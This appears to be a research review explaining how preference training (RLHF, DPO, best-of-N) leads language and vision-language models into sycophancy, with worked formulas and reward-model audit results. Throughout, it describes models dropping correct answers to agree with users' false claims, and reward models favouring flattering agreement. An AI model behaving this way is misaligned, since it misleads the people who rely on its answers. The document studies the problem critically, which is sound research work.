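# Sycophancy from human feedback training: how models come to trust the user's words over what they see

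## Background: sycophancy, preference training and vision-language models

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with or accommodates a user more than the evidence warrants. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from models that accept images. A user supplies a photograph and asks how many people are on the pedestrian crossing. The model correctly answers that there are three. The user then writes that, on careful observation, there are no people on the crossing. The photograph is the same and the user gives no argument, yet the model apologises and agrees that the crossing is empty. Three models changed their answer in this example.

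A common explanation for sycophancy is the way developers train chat models. People compare pairs of answers and, other things being equal, tend to prefer the one that matches the user's beliefs. A model optimised to win these comparisons learns to agree with users, and this tendency carries over to questions about pictures. Researchers have measured the earlier steps mainly in text, and the extension to pictures is still partly an inference.

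### Forms of sycophancy

The crossing exchange is an example of factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. The model's first answer shows that it would have rejected this claim. In feedback sycophancy, the model's assessment of an essay or a proof shifts with how the user appears to feel about the work. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) studied both forms in commercial assistants.

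Social sycophancy is broader than factual sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a term from sociology for the self-image that a person tries to keep up in front of others. In one example, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The forum's readers blamed the writer, while OpenAI's GPT-4o commended the intention to clean up. On open-ended requests for advice, the eight models tested offered emotional validation in 76% of cases on average, against 22% for human respondents. Tests for factual sycophancy cannot cover such requests, because the requests contain no claim that anyone could look up.

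The distinction matters because a model can do well on one form of sycophancy and badly on another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of how readily models yield to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on the benchmark built by Cheng and colleagues.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 model behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed far less about what counts as sycophancy. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 is perfect, although the average over all 106 gave a stable ordering. Changing from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back ranked highest.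 Unwarranted praise also scored high, at 1.74, but deference conveyed only through tone or by avoiding criticism scored close to neutral.

Researchers disagree partly on principle about what counts as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes defining it as affirming the user in place of independent judgment, even without a factual error. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) objects that the word implies a bid for human approval, while none of the studies it reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. It suggests "agreeableness bias" as a more modest name. This report focuses on the factual form because experts recognise it most readily, researchers have studied it most (44 of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed cover open agreement with a checkable error), and it is the form that can be checked against a photograph. *Pander Score* (2026)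 usefully refines the definition by counting support for a claim as sycophantic when it follows the user's stance further than any new evidence the user has supplied would justify.

### From ratings to a trained model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate curated examples of prompts with good responses. In preference training, it then learns from judgments of which response is better. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes these three stages as the current standard, to which some developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

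The best-known kind of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early and well-documented case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for the supervised stage. They then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking was converted into pairwise comparisons. The trained raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Other people had written most of the prompts, so the raters had to guess what those users wanted. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, and asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

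Comparisons cover only the responses that somebody has ranked. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

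Under this formula, raters are equally likely to choose either of two replies with equal rewards. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. Suppose that raters saw many pairs like the two possible replies at the crossing, and picked the apology over the correct count in 60 of 100 comparisons. A reward model that fitted those choices exactly would score the apology higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, because a reply's correctness affects its score only through the raters' choices.

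In the last step, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. They do not let it chase the reward without limit. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base policy).

In this literature, a policy is a model treated as a set of probabilities over possible responses. The base policy is the model before this optimisation, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of response that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A large β usually keeps the model closer to the base policy, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and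 Procaccia, 2026) weights the penalty by 1/β, so a large β in its formulas lets the model move further away.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one and measuring both against the base policy. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats RLHF and DPO as one family of methods, and "preference training" here covers both.

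In a survey of specialists by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. The survey measured only opinion, however, and nearly half of the respondents had written papers in the review. But when Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three open model families, they found it largely in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

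### How a picture enters a language model

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes with these vectors. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text, so it must also turn images into vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, which does this simply, with a vision encoder and a trainable matrix. The encoder, a separate network already trained on captioned images, converts the image into a set of visual features. The matrix then projects each feature into a vector of the same length as the word vectors.

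In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, and a linear projection fits them to the language model. Such a model would receive the whole scene at the crossing as 256 vectors, and a person far from the camera might occupy a small part of one or two. Encoders are common but not essential. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) notes that Gemma 4 12B feeds patches of pixels to the language model without one.

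*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the Qwen 2.5 VL models as sitting in the context "like the embedding of any other token". The model then combines image and text through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight and blends the tokens' contents in proportion. The weights in each calculation sum to one, so a larger share for some tokens leaves less for the rest. Training treats the two kinds of token differently. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model learns to predict only the text tokens, while visual tokens serve only as input.

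By the second round of the crossing exchange, a single sequence holds the visual tokens, the question, the model's first answer and the user's contradiction, and the model bases its reply on all of them. No rule in the design gives the image priority over text about it, so the model must have learned any such priority in training.

### Three rivals to visual evidence

Visual sycophancy occurs when a model endorses a user's claim that contradicts an image, a video or other perceptual input. The user's claim is one possible cause of a wrong answer about an image, but the answer alone is not enough to identify the cause.

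Other text in the prompt, such as a false caption or a mistaken passage in an attached document, can have the same effect even when the user gives no opinion. *Words or Vision* (2025) paired images with contradictory text and found that models tended to follow the text, which it calls "blind faith in text". The effect was stronger when the text was relevant to the question and when it came before the image. Larger language models showed slightly less of it, up to a point. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that the cause may be the imbalance between text-only and multimodal training data. This explanation does not involve human ratings, so it competes directly with the explanation from preference training.

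The remaining candidate is a language prior, the answer a model would give from typical patterns in text without using the image. It can cause errors even when there is no misleading text. In text, for example, dogs almost always have four legs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this kind of prior by generating pictures of 91 familiar animals with one extra leg, such as five-legged dogs and three-legged birds, and asking models to count the legs. A model that answers "four" for the dog is not deferring to anyone. *CounterCount* (2026), a later test of the same kind, traces such priors to the pretrained language model inside every vision-language model.

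Experiments can distinguish between possible causes of a model's error. If the model still makes the error after the experimenter deletes the user's claim, the claim did not cause it. If a false statement misleads the model equally often as a caption and as the user's opinion, there is little reason to attribute the error to sycophancy. Many published tests vary only one of these factors, so a high error rate in them has more than one possible explanation.

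Models don't always favor text over images. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) asked models to report what a caption said while showing them a contradictory image. Several, including InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, reported the image instead. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They treat a model's answer as a combination of prior beliefs and evidence from each source, and separate the strength of the evidence from the weight the model gives it. A model can then follow the text even though it gives visual evidence more weight, because the image provided little evidence. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this account. When prompts misstated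 the number of objects in an image, models stopped correcting the number as the true count rose. Many objects are hard to count, so the model has weaker visual evidence against the prompt.

### When deference is right

Suppose the user at the crossing had taken the photograph and wrote that the three figures were cardboard cut-outs for a road-safety campaign. A sensible model would change its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use "in-context updating" for any revision of an answer based on information in the prompt, and regard factual sycophancy as a case where a user's bare assertion gets more weight than it deserves. They judge whether a revision is justified by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true, since good evidence can mislead and an unsupported guess can be right.

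Tests therefore need to measure two rates. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons for the user's wrong one. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when the user supplies the right one. SycEval similarly distinguishes "regressive" changes, from correct to incorrect, from "progressive" changes, from incorrect to correct. A model that always adopts the user's answer scores 100% on both rates. If a test measured only the sycophancy rate, a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score of zero, even though it also ignores every valid correction.

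A high correction rate can also mislead. In tests by Li and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 had a sycophancy rate of 94.6% and a correction rate of 98.6%, but the correction rate fell to 3.0% when the user's hint left out the right answer. The model had been copying the user in both cases. The user's message in these tests is a bare assertion whether it is true or false, so its wording barely helps the model tell which it is. To accept the true assertions and reject the false ones, a model has to look at the image again or judge accurately how far to trust its first reading.

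## Why raters and reward models favour agreement

Preference training explains sycophancy only if people choose agreement more often than accuracy would justify and reward models score it higher. Researchers can check these two conditions separately.

### What people's choices reward

The best-known evidence is an analysis in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses to each prompt. The researchers took 15,000 of these pairs at random and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences. A feature was worth +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were level. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated how much each feature counted:

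P(people prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is the value of a feature and each α is its weight. The function σ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the weighted sum takes the place of the difference in reward. The analysis started from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, got about 72% right, so the 23 features capture much of what is predictable in these choices. Even the largest effects were only about six percentage points, raising a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56% when the two responses were otherwise equal. Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect in the main analysis, followed by sounding authoritative, showing empathy,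 relevance to the query and truthfulness. People therefore rewarded truth as well as agreement. When the researchers repeated the analysis, leaving out either a sixth of the data or one feature each time, matching the user's beliefs always stayed near the top, although authoritativeness sometimes had a larger effect.

This result does not show that people reward agreement with false claims. Matching the user's preferences can make an answer better, as when a recipe respects the user's stated diet. The regression controls for GPT-4's rating of each response's truthfulness, but it pools prompts in which the user is right, wrong or merely expressing a taste.

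*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in hh-rlhf and two other datasets. A language model labelled each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and graded each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority human label in 92% of the 299 examples checked. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response.

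| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries, in a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

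Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable response in about 59% of comparisons in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. In hh-rlhf the difference was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment it was 4.1 points for valid factual claims and −2.3 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones, so annotators slightly favoured pushing back against the invalid claims. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral or interpersonal claims (23.4 points) than for valid factual ones (14.2 points). Higher stakes had no consistent effect. They roughly doubled the preference for agreement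 in Chatbot Arena (from 7.8 to 16.3 points) but reduced it in hh-rlhf (from 12.5 to 2.9 points).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery. But they add that if users in a dataset are mostly right, raters can choose agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to score agreement itself highly. A preference pair doesn't record why the rater chose one response over the other.

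Some of the preference may also be for a supportive manner rather than agreement on substance. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Supervised fine-tuning data can also have a sycophantic slant. Yang and colleagues looked in three models for a pattern of internal activations that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset evoked it. In two of the three model families, preference data scored about as high on average as supervised fine-tuning data. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning sets.

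### Choosing between a falsehood and a correction

A more direct test gives raters a false claim and asks them to choose between a response that supports it and one that corrects it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* did this with 266 misconceptions. In each prompt the user states the misconception as a belief, for example that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and asks what the assistant thinks. The researchers prepared three kinds of response:

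- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right";
- a helpful correction, which explains why the user is wrong;
- a sycophantic response, which argues persuasively that the user is right.

They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, and the belief that the sun is yellow was among the hardest.

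The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model favours agreement, because the sycophantic response was a full paragraph of argument and the bare correction was a single sentence that gave no reasons. Helpful corrections usually outscored the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

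The researchers then asked crowdworkers to choose between the sycophantic responses and the helpful corrections. Five people judged each pair, and they were not allowed to look anything up. The crowdworkers also tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The paper plots these rates by difficulty but doesn't list the numbers.

So both people and the reward model usually preferred truthful answers to sycophantic ones, as long as the truthful answers came with an explanation. To produce the sycophantic responses, the researchers told a model to deceive its readers, sampled 4,096 responses for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Few ordinary replies would be as polished, so the experiment is best read as a test of how well raters resist a persuasive falsehood. Its percentages do not estimate how often sycophantic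 replies win in real preference data.

### Support or shared belief

In their mathematical analysis of RLHF, Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might choose agreement over truth. Raters may favour the response that feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when they know the user is wrong. Alternatively, they may choose the response that matches their own beliefs, and so reward the user's mistake whenever they share it. The paper calls this self-agreement.

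Existing evidence gives some support to both explanations. The extra emotional validation in preferred advice fits the first. The misconception test fits the second somewhat better, since the crowdworkers were not the users and so had no mistake of their own to defend. They also did worse on claims that looked more plausible. But a rater with no prior opinion could have made the same errors after reading a convincing argument, and the experiment did not record what raters believed beforehand.

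The two explanations have different implications for images. If a user says a pedestrian crossing is empty but the rater can see three people on it, a preference for replies that match the rater's own beliefs gives the rater no reason to favour the model's apology. A liking for supportive replies could still lead the rater to favour it. This is an inference from the two explanations, and none of the studies discussed here measured it.

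If raters favour responses that agree with their own beliefs, it matters who does the rating. People who write a prompt containing a false belief usually hold that belief, whereas an independent rater holds it only by coincidence. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and chat models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, which they call author-coupled labelling. The effect should be largest for unusual mistakes, because many independent raters would share the common ones.

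The paper does not test this conjecture, and there appears to be no direct test elsewhere. A good test would have the people who wrote a set of prompts and a group of strangers rate the same responses. The closest evidence is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets. Agreement had a clear advantage in hh-rlhf, whose crowdworkers judged responses as if the requests were their own, and in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the reply they like. It had almost no advantage in Community Alignment.

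That pattern is compatible with the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to support it strongly. They contain different mixtures of claims. Chatbot Arena usually pairs responses from two different models, while Community Alignment offers four responses at a time. Another possible reason, suggested by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, is that annotators in a study of values may judge more critically than people picking a favourite.

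### From choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also work out how a bias in raters' choices becomes a bias in the reward. Their analysis centres on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it. For a given prompt, they define the mixed-pair bias statistic as

B = average over mixed pairs of ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response. The average gives more weight to responses that the base policy is more likely to produce. The quantity ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of the agreeing response winning. It is zero when p is 50%, positive when agreement wins more often, and negative when correction does.

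Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for any pair equal the difference between the two rewards. The average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs is therefore the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. If raters' choices follow the formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, B equals the reward gap. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair, as in the earlier crossing example, both are about 0.41. This gap is modest, but later optimisation can amplify it.

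When p varies between pairs, the overall share of wins no longer determines the gap. Suppose that nine-tenths of the agreeing responses are polite concessions, which beat any correction 60% of the time. The remaining tenth are absurd, perhaps inventing an optical illusion to explain away the people on the crossing, and they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins about 54% of all comparisons, yet

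B = 0.9 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.36 − 0.46 ≈ −0.09.

The average reward now favours correction. The reward model has to score a response that loses 99 times in 100 about 4.6 below the correction, which is enough to cancel eleven of the 60% wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however close agreement's overall win rate is to 100%. Agreement can also lose most comparisons but have a higher average reward, if raters strongly reject a few of the corrections. Knowing that "raters chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time" is therefore not enough to tell which answer has the higher average reward.

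Real choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and then the fitted gap can differ from B. The paper gives a lower limit for this case:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is 0.41 and the probabilities all lie between 20% and 80%, the gap must be positive if the average error is below about 6.5 percentage points. With larger errors, it can be negative. In an artificial example with four responses, B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

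### Audits of reward models

Researchers can also test for this preference directly by scoring responses with a trained reward model. Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, a set of tests for chat models. In these questions, the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's earlier one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one.

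Correction thus earned the higher average reward on most prompts, but the exceptions are numerous enough to matter. The estimate is imperfect because the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different positions, and the paper notes that it did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain nothing to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

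Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ruled out ignorance of the correct answer as an explanation. For each of five reward models, they kept only questions where the model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's right answer |
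|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal reward model would score zero in the first column and 100% in the second. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B both build on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, yet the second favoured the user's wrong answer almost twice as often. This suggests that sycophancy depends on the preference data or the training method, not just on size. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favoured the right answer only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested it, although it had picked that answer every time without a suggestion. Much of its apparent sycophancy is therefore probably instability, since even helpful changes to the prompt made it less accurate.

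Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that represents agreement and deleting it. This worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for longer or shorter answers, but it could not reduce support for users' wrong answers without side effects such as less support for their right ones. Reward models seem to represent harmful and warranted agreement in much the same way, as one would expect if they had learned from data in which agreement was often appropriate.

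They also found that when a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A hedged correction may therefore score below a confident endorsement of the user's mistake even if the reward model has no preference for agreement. The hh-rlhf regression suggests the same problem among human raters, who favoured authoritative responses.

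In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that people had no overall preference for sycophantic answers. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and used a language model to rewrite the answers so that the two in each pair differed mainly in how much they flattered and agreed with the user. People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time. Four reward models chose it about as often as people did, or less, but their choices still conflicted with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs.

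The clearest bias in this audit appeared in general-purpose language models acting as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, according to Bharadwaj and colleagues. This matters for training because developers often use such models in place of human raters. The reward model for Claude 2, for example, learned partly from AI judgments of harmlessness, though people judged helpfulness.

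The instructions given to an AI judge can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that sound desirable but might lead a judge to reward sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model on scores from judges whose grading instructions either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so the increase depended on which values the judge was told to reward.

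## How optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement

A reward gap in favour of agreement affects a model's answers only once developers optimise the model against that reward. Shapira and colleagues take the reward as given and work out how optimisation changes the rate at which a model agrees with false claims. The rate rises under some conditions, which they derive, and falls under others.

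### The optimal policy

In their notation, the training objective for each prompt is

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base policy).

Here β measures the pressure of optimisation, and a β of 5 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.2 in the more common notation.

The objective has an exact solution. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the optimal policy is

new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(βr(y)) / Z.

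Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. This solution is optimal because, for any candidate policy, the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the candidate's KL divergence from the solution. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so every other candidate does worse.

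Optimisation of this kind only reweights responses that the base policy could already give. If one response's reward is higher than another's by d, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e^(βd). Whether a response is true affects this reweighting only through its reward. The same solution applies to DPO.

The derivation assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately and exactly. A real model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, and its developers stop training at some point. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that increases the reward through many small updates, should come close to the derived solution if it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

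### When agreement becomes more common

Take a prompt in which the user makes a false claim. Let a(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the claim and 0 if it corrects it. The average of a is then the model's rate of agreement, and the paper's central theorem gives the change in it:

agreement after − agreement before = Cov(a, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance, taken over the base policy's responses, is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights e^(βr) and negative when correcting ones do. To derive the formula, note that the new rate of agreement is the base policy's average of a × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives the average of the product minus the product of the averages, all divided by Z, and that numerator is the covariance. The theorem holds for any bounded trait of a response, including its politeness or how much of the user's wording it repeats.

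Because every response here either agrees or corrects, the formula can also be written as a comparison of two groups. Let p be the base policy's probability of agreeing. Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) over its agreeing responses, and M₀ the average over its correcting ones. Then

agreement after − agreement before = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z.

Agreement grows if M₁ is larger than M₀ and shrinks if it is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy agrees half the time, and close to zero when it almost always does the same thing. An equivalent form is easier to calculate with:

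odds of agreeing after = odds of agreeing before × M₁ / M₀.

Shapira and colleagues also use the ratio M₁/M₀ to work out how large a penalty on agreement would cancel the increase.

Under weak optimisation, β is small and e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in agreement is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap. The change therefore has the same sign as the gap. When the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the gap equals the mixed-pair bias statistic, which connects the theory to the raters.

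### An example with a reward gap of 0.41

If raters choose the agreeing response in 60% of mixed pairs, the reward gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If we assume for simplicity that all agreeing responses to a prompt get the same reward and all correcting responses get the same lower one, M₁/M₀ is e^(0.41β). Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5, and five units multiply them by about 7.6. The table shows the resulting rates of agreement.

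| Base policy agrees | After β = 1 | After β = 5 | After β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 36.8% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 28.6% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 65.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 88.4% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 96.8% | 99.6% |

With the same rater bias and β = 5, optimisation raises the rate of agreement from 20% to about 65% in one base policy, but from 1% to only about 7% in another. A modest preference among raters can therefore make a large majority of answers sycophantic, but mainly where the base policy was already divided between agreeing and disagreeing. The largest rise at β = 5 is about 47 percentage points, from a base rate of about 27%.

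Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification effectively disappears when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge. The last column of the table suggests a weaker conclusion, because enough optimisation can overcome that confidence. A rate of 1% rises to 37% at β = 10 and to 50% at a β of about 11.3.

The base rate p is the rate of agreement after the user has made the claim, so it reflects any habit of deferring that the model picked up in earlier training, as well as factual uncertainty. A model that answers correctly when the user makes no claim, but has learned from its fine-tuning examples to give way 20% of the time, is in the same position as a model that gives way at that rate because it is uncertain of the answer.

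The example suggests why images might be a weak point. Suppose a user says a pedestrian crossing is empty when the image shows three people on it. A model that sees them clearly might agree 1% of the time, and a model that can barely make them out might agree 20% of the time. The same reward gap would raise these rates to 7% and 65%. The starting rates are invented, and although the formula allows a prompt to contain an image, Shapira and colleagues ran their experiments only on text.

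### Rare responses with very high rewards

Rewards usually vary within each group, so the average reward can be a poor guide under strong optimisation. M₁ and M₀ are averages of an exponential, so a few responses with very high rewards can dominate them as β grows.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of change. Every agreeing response earns a reward of 1. Most corrections earn 0, but a small fraction earn much more, perhaps because they explain the user's mistake unusually well. If one correction in 100 earns 3, the average correction earns only 0.03, so the gap in average reward strongly favours agreement. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, the agreement rate rises to 36% at β = 1. It then falls to 27% at β = 2 and 6% at β = 3, because the rare high-reward corrections receive most of the probability.

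A reward model that favours correction on average could also produce a sycophantic model, if a few agreeing responses score far above everything else. The paper plots the rewards of sampled responses for three prompts, and the distributions are skewed to different degrees. Their shape therefore varies with real reward models too, although three prompts cannot show how often it causes optimisation to reverse the average preference.

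### Choosing the best of N responses

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Increasing N makes the optimisation stronger.

To analyse this, let U(y) be the probability that a random response from the base policy scores no higher than y. For y to be selected it must beat the other N − 1 responses, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1), and it can occupy any of the N places in the sample. Ignoring ties, its probability of being the final answer is therefore its base probability × N × U(y)^(N−1). The change in agreement is

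agreement after − agreement before = N × Cov(a, U^(N−1)).

This has the same form as the earlier theorem, but uses a power of the response's rank instead of the exponential of its reward. Unlike the theorem, it describes the actual procedure exactly and does not assume perfect training.

Since only ranks matter, even a small gap in score can have a large effect if it is consistent. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, however slightly, the final answer is a correction only when all N responses are corrections. With N = 5, a 20% base rate of agreement rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and a 1% base rate rises to 4.9%. Confidence again protects the model at small N, but at N = 100 even the 1% base rate rises to 63%. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting responses overlap, so agreement increases more gradually with N.

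The case with rare excellent corrections also reverses here, though more slowly. Agreement rises from 20% to 57% at N = 4 and 86% at N = 16, because most samples of these sizes contain an agreeing response but no excellent correction. Larger samples more often contain an excellent correction, which beats the agreeing responses, so agreement falls to 60% at N = 64 and 13% at N = 256. Testing only up to N = 16 would therefore suggest strong amplification, even though agreement at N = 256 is below its initial rate.

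A variant called soft best-of-n sampling connects the two methods. It chooses one candidate at random, with probability proportional to an exponential of its reward, so higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be chosen. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its output approaches the exponentially reweighted policy as the number of candidates, n, grows. If rewards are bounded, its relative shortfall in average reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

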